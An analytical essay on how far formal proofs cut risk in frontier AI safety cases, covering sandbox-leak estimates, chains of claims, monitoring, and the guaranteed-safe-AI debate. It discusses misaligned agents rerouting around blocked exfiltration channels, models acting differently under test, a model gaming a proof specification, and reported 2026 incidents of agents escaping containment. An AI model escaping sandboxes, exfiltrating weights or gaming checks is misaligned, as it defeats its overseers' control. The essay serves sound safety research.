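Let *R* be the total risk, *s* the share that belongs to the route the proof closes, and *d* the fraction of that route's risk that remains after the proof. If the other routes stay the same, the new total is

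*R*(1 − *s*) + *R* × *s* × *d* = *R* × [1 − *s*(1 − *d*)]

The cut is therefore *s*(1 − *d*) of the original risk. Since *d* can't be less than zero, the cut can't be more than *s*, however good the proof is. Amdahl's law in computing follows the same reasoning. If one part of a program takes 10 per cent of the running time, speeding up that part can't save more than 10 per cent.

Some real shares are very small. For example, Fonseca and colleagues traced about 2 per cent of the reported bugs in unverified distributed systems to the systems' protocols.

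Work on a proof can cut the risk by more than *s*. For example, an engineer who writes down the layer's assumptions may notice a second network connection and remove it. But the extra reduction comes from removing the connection, which the engineer could have done without a proof.

### Two versions of the sandbox example

The four subclaims list the routes by which data could leave the test environment. Together they imply the top claim, that no data leaves, so every leak involves the failure of at least one subclaim. A leak counts under the layer only if a perfect layer would have prevented it.

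The numbers below are illustrative and rest on three assumptions: 200 in 10,000 test programmes end in a serious leak, all leaks are equally bad, and the proof leaves 10 per cent of the layer's risk. In one version, the layer is small and testers have sent it a million forbidden requests. In the other, the layer is new and complicated, but the agent's machine has a single, carefully checked network route and the policy is short.

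| Route | Well-tested layer, before | After proof | New layer, before | After proof |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The layer carries out a forbidden action | 10 | 1 | 160 | 16 |
| Data bypasses the layer | 80 | 80 | 16 | 16 |
| The policy permits something by mistake | 50 | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Permitted actions carry data out | 60 | 60 | 14 | 14 |
| **Total per 10,000** | **200** | **191** | **200** | **56** |

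The proof cuts the risk by 4.5 per cent for the well-tested layer and by 72 per cent for the new one. A flawless proof would cut it by 5 and 80 per cent respectively. For the well-tested layer, that would only bring the total down to 190, so a reviewer has little reason to argue about whether *d* is 10 per cent or 1 per cent, and the estimate of *s* matters far more.

Usually, *s* is the harder number to defend, though experiments can help with parts of it. *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, describes a hypothetical developer whose testers try to defeat the safeguards on an AI assistant. The developer estimates how much effort this takes and puts the result into a quantitative "uplift model" of the risk from misuse. Testers could similarly measure how long a capable model takes to get data past each part of a sandbox. They can't do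 this for a channel nobody has thought of, so the share for data that bypasses the layer will always include some guesswork.

Where guesses remain, a range shows the uncertainty better than a single figure. If experts put the layer's share of the total risk anywhere between 5 and 30 per cent, a proof that leaves a tenth of the layer's risk cuts the total by between 4.5 and 27 per cent.

### When closing one route makes others likelier

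The calculation so far assumes the risk from the other routes stays the same. This is reasonable for accidents, since an agent stopped from leaking a file by mistake won't look for another way to leak it. But a misaligned agent that wants to send the file out might try another route if one is blocked.

Let *r* be the fraction of the removed risk that reappears on other routes. The cut then falls to *s*(1 − *d*)(1 − *r*). If half the removed risk reappears, the total for the well-tested layer is 195.5, a cut of about 2 per cent. For the new layer it is 128, a cut of 36 per cent instead of 72. If all of it reappears, the proof changes the agent's method but leaves the total risk the same.

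Attackers do adapt in this way. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* (2025), a summary of the International AI Safety Report, describes tests in which layered protections failed when attackers wrote prompts to target each filter in sequence. In these tests people attacked AI models, so the results don't supply a value of *r* for an agent in a sandbox, but they do make zero a poor default.

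A developer who trusts the proof can also increase the remaining risk by giving the agent more access or monitoring it less closely, which makes all the other routes likelier. Suppose each becomes 10 per cent likelier. With the well-tested layer, their total rises from 190 to 209 and the layer adds 1, so the overall risk is higher than before the proof. A rise of just under 5 per cent is enough to cancel the proof's benefit. With the new layer, the other routes would have to become more than four times as likely to cancel the benefit.

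### How confidence falls along a chain of claims

A safety case is organised by claims, and a long list of them may all have to be true. If *n* claims are independent and an assessor has confidence *p* in each, the confidence that all of them are true is *p*ⁿ:

| Number of necessary claims | 95% confidence in each | 99% in each | 99.9% in each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 81% | 96% | 99.6% |
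| 7 | 70% | 93% | 99.3% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 98% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% | 95% |

Proving one claim beyond doubt divides the overall confidence in the argument by the confidence the assessor already had in that claim. In a chain of 20 claims, each held with 95 per cent confidence, that raises the overall confidence only from 36 to 38 per cent.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried this kind of calculation on an argument about cyber misuse. The argument comes from *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). Nobody can test a model for types of cyberattack that don't exist yet, so the template relies on noticing a new type quickly and withdrawing the model. The claim is that this takes at most seven days, and three subclaims support it:

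- Incident monitoring detects every novel cyberattack within one day.
- The developer updates the safety case within five days of detection.
- The developer takes the system offline within one day of the top-level safety claim becoming false.

For illustration, the researchers assumed that the evidence gives these subclaims probabilities of 60, 90 and 80 per cent. Each subclaim also depends on a side-claim, an extra condition such as the evidence having a trustworthy source, and they gave these side-claims probabilities of 80, 90 and 70 per cent. They gave 80 per cent to a further side-claim, that the three subclaims together establish the main one.

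The researchers combined the seven numbers in two ways. Multiplying them gives a confidence of about 17 per cent. The other method, the sum of doubts, adds up the seven doubts and subtracts the total from 1. The doubts come to 1.5, which would make the confidence negative, so the researchers round it up to zero. Zero means that these seven numbers don't guarantee any confidence in the claim, not that the claim is false.

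Only multiplication assumes that the claims are independent, although Barrett and colleagues write that both methods do. The chance that at least one claim is false cannot exceed the sum of the doubts, whether or not the claims depend on each other. Subtracting that sum from 100 per cent therefore always gives a valid lower limit on the confidence that every claim is true. The upper limit is the confidence in the weakest claim. The same seven numbers are therefore compatible with any confidence from 0 to 60 per cent, depending on how the claims are related. They may well be related, since, as Barrett and colleagues point out, the same team and budget may be behind all three.

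The researchers also calculated that 95 per cent confidence in the seven-day claim requires about 99.3 per cent confidence in each of its seven parts, whichever method the assessor uses. They expect this to be very hard to achieve, and the seven-day claim is only a small part of the full safety case.

One proposal for making the starting probabilities less subjective is to have language models play the experts in a Delphi exercise, a structured way of collecting expert estimates. Other people could repeat this exercise more easily than a meeting of human experts. But models trained on similar text may agree because they make the same mistakes, so repeatable estimates could still be wrong.

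The example also helps in deciding where to spend effort. An engineer might prove that the program for taking the system offline works, though people would still have to decide when to use it. Even if this proof raised the evidence for that subclaim from 80 to 100 per cent, the total would rise only from 17 to 22 per cent. Raising the evidence about incident monitoring to 100 per cent would bring the total to 29 per cent, but nobody knows how to prove that monitoring detects every novel attack.

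Under these methods, each added claim that carries any doubt lowers the overall score, so a thorough safety case can score worse than one that leaves its assumptions out. Assessors can correct for this by hand, but Barrett and colleagues admit that such corrections are subjective. The two methods come from *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022), which describes numerical confidence as useful mainly for less critical systems and for judging doubts that nobody can resolve. For those doubts, Bloomfield and Rushby want assessors to consider both likelihood and consequences, and to record in the safety case which risks they accept.

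Low confidence in a chain of claims also does not necessarily mean a high risk of harm. Someone might be only 60 per cent sure that all four sandbox subclaims are true and still put the chance of a leak at 2 per cent, because an unlisted channel does no harm unless an agent finds and uses it. The decision-maker needs to know how likely harm is, and the estimate by routes comes closer to this than the chain calculation, which gives the probability that all the claims are true.

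### Residual claims in current frontier safety cases

Two statements that OpenAI published in late 2026 indicate which claims safety cases depend on in practice. In its September guidelines, OpenAI asks for evidence about technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. Its November statement describes four layers of protection, including alignment, sandboxing and monitoring. Five kinds of unproven claim recur in these and related documents.

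The **alignment** claim is that the model won't try to do harm or exceed its instructions. In November, OpenAI wrote that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" during research. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI had already withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which did worse than its predecessor in tests of whether it was honest about its own actions and asked permission before going beyond its task. In this case, the alignment claim failed before release, when testing could still prevent harm.

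**Elicitation.** Developers also claim that their tests bring out what a model can do and how it would behave. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model exposed new kinds of failure that pre-deployment evaluations had missed. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. According to The Indian Express, the September guidelines call for developers to track this.

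**Monitoring.** A monitor has to notice the behaviour and raise the alarm early enough for someone to act. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. A serious problem could therefore continue for an hour after a concern surfaces, even if everyone meets these targets. The claim may also get harder to support over time, since InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI found monitoring becomes more difficult as models become more capable.

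**Configuration.** OpenAI's research systems now use restricted sandboxes, virtual machines and network perimeters that cut the whole cluster off from the internet. All of these have to be set up correctly and stay that way. Engineers can automate more of the checking for this claim than for the others.

A safety case depends on reviewers using their vetoes when they should and on staff answering alerts. OpenAI's guidelines would reportedly make senior managers accountable for safety cases in their performance reviews. They also recommend that a training run pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. The automatic pause leaves less to assume about staff, because the timer is a small program with an exact specification, and an engineer could prove that it works. The safety case would still have to assume that whoever acknowledges the alert takes it seriously.

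Outside assessors are starting to examine some of these claims. Apollo Research, one of the four organisations that signed agreements with OpenAI in November, will assess whether training gave models a reason to subvert safeguards, whether strong tests bring out such behaviour, whether models have attempted it in internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. Nobody could currently prove any of these four claims. thezvi reports that Apollo will have six people working on the assessment for four months.

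The share of risk that each claim covers also changes during a model's life. OpenAI says it depends more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, and that alignment and system-level controls become more important as models gain access. Employees can let a model in internal use reach more of the internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. A proof about a sandbox might therefore cover a large share of the risk during training and very little a month later, so developers need to redo the estimate at each stage.

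### Which claims failed in 2026

OpenAI's AI agents got past their containment more than once in 2026. In September a configuration claim failed, but monitoring caught the breach quickly.

The July incident involved several kinds of claim. OpenAI concluded that developers shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone. It later replayed the recorded activity with its expanded monitoring, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox. Business Today reports that this was more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. Better monitoring coverage might have prevented the worst of the harm, although a replay of a known incident is an easier test than a new one. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) emphasises human decisions, including how OpenAI's staff tested and supervised an unreleased model and how soon they resumed work after a partial fix.

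This evidence fits the view that residual claims carry most of the risk, but it is weaker than it looks. Formally proven containment layers for AI agents barely existed in 2026, so they had little opportunity to fail or to prevent an escape. A proof about the sandbox software might have stopped any escape that depended on a fault in that software, so such incidents belong in the covered share. A few incidents at one company are also too few to estimate *s*. Developers could start by recording, for every escape and near miss, which subclaim was false and whether it was the kind of claim that can be formally proved.

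### When a small cut is still worth having

Preventing a small share of incidents can greatly reduce harm if those incidents are the most severe. Suppose that a leak through the well-tested layer could release the model itself, which would be 100 times as bad as an ordinary leak. The layer's 10 leaks then count as 1,000 ordinary leaks, and the 190 leaks through other routes still count as 190. The proof prevents 9 of the layer's 10 leaks, which reduces the number of leaks by only 4.5 per cent but reduces the weighted total by 76 per cent, from 1,190 to 290.

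Developers may also set separate requirements for the worst outcomes, whatever the average risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* normally requires safeguards before deployment, but it also requires them during development for models that reach "Critical" capability. If a proof rules out the route to an outcome that a developer has decided it can't accept, the proof's value shouldn't be measured by its effect on average risk.

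The proof might also free reviewers for other work. Suppose a team spends 100 hours per release checking the well-tested layer, and rerunning the proof takes 10. If the team spends the other 90 hours looking for channels that bypass the layer, and this reduces leaks by that route from 80 to 60 per 10,000, the extra search removes 20 leaks while the proof removes 9. The total falls to 171 per 10,000. This works only if managers reassign the time and the proof takes no more time than it saves. Dassault's experience with flight software suggests that the savings may not start until the second release.

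The well-tested layer's share of the risk grows as other safeguards improve. If better configuration, policies and monitoring cut leaks through the other three routes by nine-tenths, from 190 to 19, the layer accounts for 10 of the remaining 29 leaks, or about a third of the risk. If the developer's target is no more than 5 leaks per 10,000 programmes, the layer alone exceeds it. The developer then can't meet the target without making the layer more reliable, even though doing so today would lower the total by at most 5 per cent.

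## The dispute over what proofs contribute to frontier AI safety

People who estimate risk the same way can still disagree about the value of proofs, because they expect different amounts of harm to occur through components that engineers can verify. Some researchers want quantitative guarantees for whole AI systems. Others value proofs about the infrastructure around AI, even if whole-system proofs are never achieved. Sceptics think the most dangerous properties depend on a physical and social world that nobody can model well enough.

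### Guarantees for whole systems

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably Safe Systems* that "no matter how superintelligent an AI is, it can't do what's provably impossible". They consider an adversarial AI more intelligent than any person. It could fake good behaviour in tests, but it couldn't produce a valid proof of a false theorem, and a cheap, simple machine can check proofs.

Tegmark and Omohundro want secure hardware to carry out an action only after checking a proof that the action meets a formal specification. In one of their examples, terrorists use AI to design a virus and drones to spread it. To prevent this, design programs wouldn't produce anything that wasn't provably safe for humans, data centres wouldn't run uncertified AI programs, and DNA synthesis machines and drones wouldn't operate without proofs. They expect the most powerful programs in this world to be ordinary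 code rather than neural networks. AI would discover useful algorithms and then rewrite them as code that carries its own proof.

They would start with easier targets, such as proving that nobody can log in to a computer without valid credentials, before trying to specify "don't drive humanity extinct".

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, turned this into a more general framework. Tegmark and Omohundro are among the 17 authors. A "guaranteed safe" system needs:

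- a **world model**, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings;
- a **safety specification**, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a **verifier**, which provides a checkable guarantee that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model.

The guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of harm. The world model can be inaccurate, as long as it includes every relevant effect and its errors overstate the risk. For example, if a water tank can fill faster in the model than in reality, a controller that keeps the modeled tank from overflowing will also keep the real one from overflowing.

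Dalrymple and colleagues think testing can't provide this kind of assurance. ChatGPT's developers evaluated it for months, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. An AI might also recognise a test and behave differently, or change the conditions the test assumed. For example, if human drivers become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to them, a million safe miles recorded before that change are weaker evidence of future safety.

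They also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4 per cent per decade. This is a good argument for mathematical models but a weaker one for proofs, because bridge engineers use calculations, safety margins and inspections to make failure unlikely, without proving that a bridge will stand.

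Any guarantee of this kind is also limited by doubt about the world model. Suppose the verifier proves that the probability of harm is at most *ε* if the model is adequate, and an assessor gives a probability of *δ* to the model being inadequate. Then

P(harm) ≤ *ε* + *δ*

If *ε* is one in a million and *δ* is one in 100, the limit is still about one in 100. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for a whole set of models, which helps if at least one of them is adequate but doesn't help with an effect that they all leave out.

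### Where Safeguarded AI stands

Dalrymple tried to put these ideas into practice at ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, as the first director of its Safeguarded AI programme. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind verifiable "gatekeepers".

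His successor has changed the plan. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's May 2026 thesis, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become "less likely". The programme now focuses on making society more resilient. It has also moved £18 million from training specialised AI models to building verification tools.

In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected. He thought they would probably soon have many of the abilities the programme had planned to fund, and that he would more likely than not have rejected every team applying to develop those abilities. ARIA also cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems.

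According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page, the programme has £59 million in total. It is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android devices. The programme ends in late 2027.

None of this shows that whole-system guarantees are impossible, and ARIA says it still believes in the vision. But the programme's best evidence by the end of 2027 will probably be about verified software, which people can value without believing in whole-system guarantees. ARIA also concedes that events have disproved its hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available, and a gatekeeper can't protect people from an AI that someone runs without it.

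### Proofs for infrastructure and boundaries

Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Singapore Consensus*, set out research priorities from a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. They point out that guarantees can apply to only some parts of a system and still leave less for people to control actively. They suggest proofs about containment measures, AI-written code, and the software that connects a model to its tools. They concede that current methods can't give strong assurance about the behaviour of frontier systems. Tegmark coordinated the writing and Dalrymple contributed, which shows that people can support proofs about components now and still hope for more later.

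Gekker and colleagues argue for proofs about components in their July 2026 agenda. They expect AI agents to become too numerous and fast for people to monitor most of what they do, and some agents may look for weaknesses in the systems that run them. A proof can rule out a whole class of weaknesses at once. Even if engineers can define only some properties formally, proving those leaves a hostile agent with fewer weaknesses to exploit.

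One proposal is a network that provably limits how much data an agent can upload. If a model takes up 1,000 gigabytes and the limit is 1 gigabyte a day, an agent would need more than two and a half years to send out a full copy, even if it hid the data in permitted messages. The proof doesn't depend on what any message means. However, the limit would not protect something as small as a password.

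The agenda's ninth-place ranking for importance gives this view some support, but less than it might seem to. The importance scores came from a workshop where 14 people rated each proposal from 1 to 5. The researchers converted the ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 before averaging them. The proposal was also narrower than formal verification in general, since it concerned provable ways to stop a misaligned AI from taking specific actions, such as copying itself out.

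Its average was 35.20. Ten ratings would produce exactly this figure if three people gave it a 5, five gave it a 4 and two gave it a 3:

(3 × 100 + 5 × 10 + 2 × 1) / 10 = 35.2

If one of the three top ratings had been a 4, the average would have fallen to 26.2 and the proposal would have dropped out of the top ten. Gekker and colleagues warn that their scale may amplify extreme ratings.

Formal verification didn't make the separate list of the ten most cost-effective priorities. That list ranks priorities by average importance divided by estimated effort, and divided again by the number of existing efforts plus one. Formal verification scored 0.03, while an online hub for security resources came first with 2.29, despite an importance score of only 8.75. Permission frameworks for AI agents, which ranked third for importance, also scored 0.03. The method seems to penalize large engineering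 projects heavily, and AI-written proofs could raise formal verification's score by reducing the effort required.

### The missing model of the world

Sceptics point out that a proof is about symbols. Engineers verify parts of the software in self-driving cars, but no manufacturer can prove that its cars won't crash. Formal checks for the Mars landing of NASA's Perseverance rover covered bugs in the landing software, not the landing itself. By one estimate, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk of failure on a Mars mission.

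Critics find the DNA example especially unrealistic. To prove that a new sequence is safe for humans, someone would have to predict what it does in a human body. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing library, says in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

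Misinformation may be even harder to model. A chatbot's developer doesn't know where an answer will end up or who will read it, and a genuine photograph can mislead people when someone presents it out of context.

Defenders reply that critics often attack a stronger proposal than anyone needs. For example, engineers could specify and prove that a DNA synthesis machine will refuse to make anything on a list of known pathogens. This is a sensible use of proof, but it doesn't cover new pathogens. Tegmark and Omohundro also do make the stronger proposal, asking for designs that are "provably safe for humans".

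Hatfield-Dodds also objects that the world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather ask directly which threats matter and why they would or wouldn't cause harm. He doubts that verified software can replace neural networks, because it won't do as well at the tasks where machine learning is best. He also doesn't think developers can avoid the danger by building AI tools instead of agents, because anyone can ask a tool for the best next action, carry it out automatically, and repeat.

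Using a cautious world model addresses part of this criticism. Proving that a machine makes only the items on an approved list doesn't require simulating a human body. But if a chatbot's world model assumes that any text could do harm, the proof can show only that the chatbot is safe when it outputs nothing. The sceptics' argument is therefore strongest where a world model cautious enough to be trusted would rule out nearly everything useful.

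They also ask how anyone can know that a proof describes the machine they are using. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the computer that runs it. Ammann lists this among the programme's open problems.

### Omohundro's replies

In online discussions with critics, Omohundro accepts that engineers will have to combine proven components in unproven ways for some time. He thinks this would be better than what we usually have now, but he regards every unproven part as a potential vulnerability.

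He advises designing systems so that safety doesn't depend on anything unpredictable. For example, nobody can say in advance how long a computer will take to solve some search problems. But a program can stop searching after a fixed time and switch to a safe alternative, and an engineer can prove that it does. The simplex architecture uses the same idea.

Omohundro also argues that writing proofs shouldn't be much harder than the reasoning developers already do. A formal proof is usually about four to ten times as long as the informal version. A programmer with a correct argument that the code is safe should therefore be able to formalize it, especially with help from AI. If the programmer has none, Omohundro thinks nobody should deploy the code where it could hurt people.

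This is persuasive for code, where the informal argument already uses terms with exact meanings. A developer's reasons for believing that a chatbot won't manipulate anyone don't use such terms, so writing them out at ten times the length wouldn't turn them into a proof.

Omohundro suggests treating assumptions about the physical world the way cryptographers treat theirs. They can't prove that certain functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, so they adopt this as an axiom and test it in many settings. He admits that this is risky for physics if a powerful AI might find a way to violate the assumptions. He would like provable estimates of how likely an assumption is to be true, but doubts that the philosophical foundations for them exist yet. This leaves *δ* in the formula above a matter of judgement, which is a large concession to the sceptics.

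### What the incompleteness theorem proves

Hasan (2026) claims in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* that verification has a limit no amount of computing power can overcome. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string *x*, written *K*(*x*), is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity because no program much shorter than the record can print it.

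Hasan encodes an AI system's input, its output and the policy as a single string *x*. The statement *P*(*x*) means that the output complies with the policy. The theorem is about any formal system that proves only true statements and whose proofs a computer can list one by one. For every sufficiently large number *n*, such a system can't prove any statement of the form

*P*(*x*) and *K*(*x*) > *n*

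The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the system can prove such statements for arbitrarily large *n*.
2. Write a program that goes through all the proofs until it finds one for a chosen *n*, then prints the *x* in that statement.
3. This program is short. It might need 10,000 bits for its fixed instructions and a few dozen more to store an *n* of one million.
4. The complexity of *x* is therefore only slightly above 10,000 bits. But the system has proved that it is more than a million, and the system proves only true statements.

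The argument hardly uses *P*(*x*). The difficulty comes from the other half of the statement, because Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that a formal system can't prove that particular strings have very high complexity. The theorem doesn't prevent anyone from proving *P*(*x*) on its own.

For example, let *P*(*x*) mean that log *x* contains at most 300 messages. A script can count the messages however complex they are, and the count gives a proof. The induction proof about the 300-message counter is more general, since one short argument covers every log the counter's program could produce.

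Hasan then concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above a given complexity. This doesn't follow from the theorem, and the message log is a counterexample. The conclusion is true for some other policies because no sound formal system can prove every true statement of the form "this program never stops", but this has been known since Alan Turing's work in 1936. Engineers don't need such a system, because they can write a particular program with a proof in mind and reject it if they can't find the proof.

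Hasan recommends attaching a separate proof to each output, and so doesn't object to narrow proofs. But if the formal system couldn't prove that an output complies, there would be no proof in that system to attach. Sceptics have much better arguments than this theorem.

### How much severe harm crosses a checkable boundary?

Tegmark and Omohundro write that AI computations endanger people only when they lead to harmful actions in the world. If most catastrophes require a machine to do something recognisable, such as copying a model's weights or making a pathogen, then checks on those actions could prevent a lot of harm. Sceptics worry more about permitted text that persuades or misleads its readers.

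Incident investigators could gather evidence on how much boundary proofs contribute by asking whether a flawless boundary would have prevented each serious incident. Some of the worst outcomes have never happened, so developers would also need exercises in which testers assume that the containment layer works perfectly and try to cause a severe outcome in a simulation, using only permitted actions. If capable models and skilled people usually fail even with plenty of time, sceptics should accept that boundary proofs cover a large share of the risk. If they usually succeed, supporters of those proofs should put more effort elsewhere.

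### Can useful agents live with narrow interfaces?

Gekker and colleagues warn that verified systems mustn't be so restrictive that they prevent productive work, because organisations will use AI agents extensively anyway. Coding agents are the hardest case because they may need software, documents and services from outside even when their shell runs inside an isolated machine.

The contract monitor ContrAgent barely reduced success on permitted customer-service tasks, which is encouraging, but customer-service agents already use a small set of well-defined tools.

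A better test would give the same agents several months of ordinary work, some behind a narrow verified boundary and others with the usual access. Researchers should compare how much work the agents finish and how many exceptions their users request, since each exception opens another route to the outside world. Sceptics who expected narrow interfaces to be unworkable should reconsider if the list of exceptions stays short for a year. But if exceptions accumulate until the agents can reach nearly everything, supporters should admit that the proved boundary no longer protects much.

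### Do cheaper proofs lead to better specifications?

AI has made proofs much easier to produce, but sceptics point out that modelling and specification must come before proof, and that there is less evidence of AI helping with those steps. Ammann agrees that as proofs scale up, trust in the results depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions. Her programme therefore funds tools that help people write specifications and find hidden assumptions.

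Faster proofs could improve specifications indirectly, because an engineer who gets an answer in minutes can try several versions and see what each one permits. But AI can also produce far more specifications than anyone can read. Dalrymple argues in the ARIA interview that proof checkers give AI models feedback that is harder to game than ordinary tests, because a proof has to cover every case. This works only if the model can't make the theorem easier to prove, the way a model did with PocketFlow's empty condition on tool calls.

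Researchers could settle much of this dispute by planting wrong formulas in specifications, deleting requirements from them, and asking engineers to find the errors with and without AI tools. If the tools help engineers find both kinds of error, sceptics should become more optimistic. If they help only with wrong formulas, making proofs easier to produce will still leave the harder problem of missing requirements unsolved, because a prover can't check a requirement that isn't in the specification.

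### Does a proof make people overconfident?

Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification and wants it in the portfolio of safety research, but he objects to exaggerated claims about how much of the problem it solves. A developer who believes such claims may relax other safeguards, and if the proven layer was already well tested, even a small relaxation can cancel the proof's benefit.

Supporters can reply that a proof makes people more careful, because its assumptions are explicit and a reviewer can challenge them. The Flushing line's book of assumptions served this purpose. But people can ignore such a list, as some journalists did when they covered the Signal proof.

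An experiment could measure both effects. Researchers would give two groups of reviewers the same safety case, with a serious flaw in one of its unproven claims, and add a valid proof of another claim to one group's copy. If the reviewers who see the proof find the flaw less often, supporters should take the danger of overconfidence seriously, and developers could withhold the proof until reviewers have assessed the unproven claims. If they find it just as often or more often, sceptics should drop this objection, at least for trained reviewers. Managers may react differently, so researchers should also record how much access and monitoring agents have before and after a team obtains a proof.
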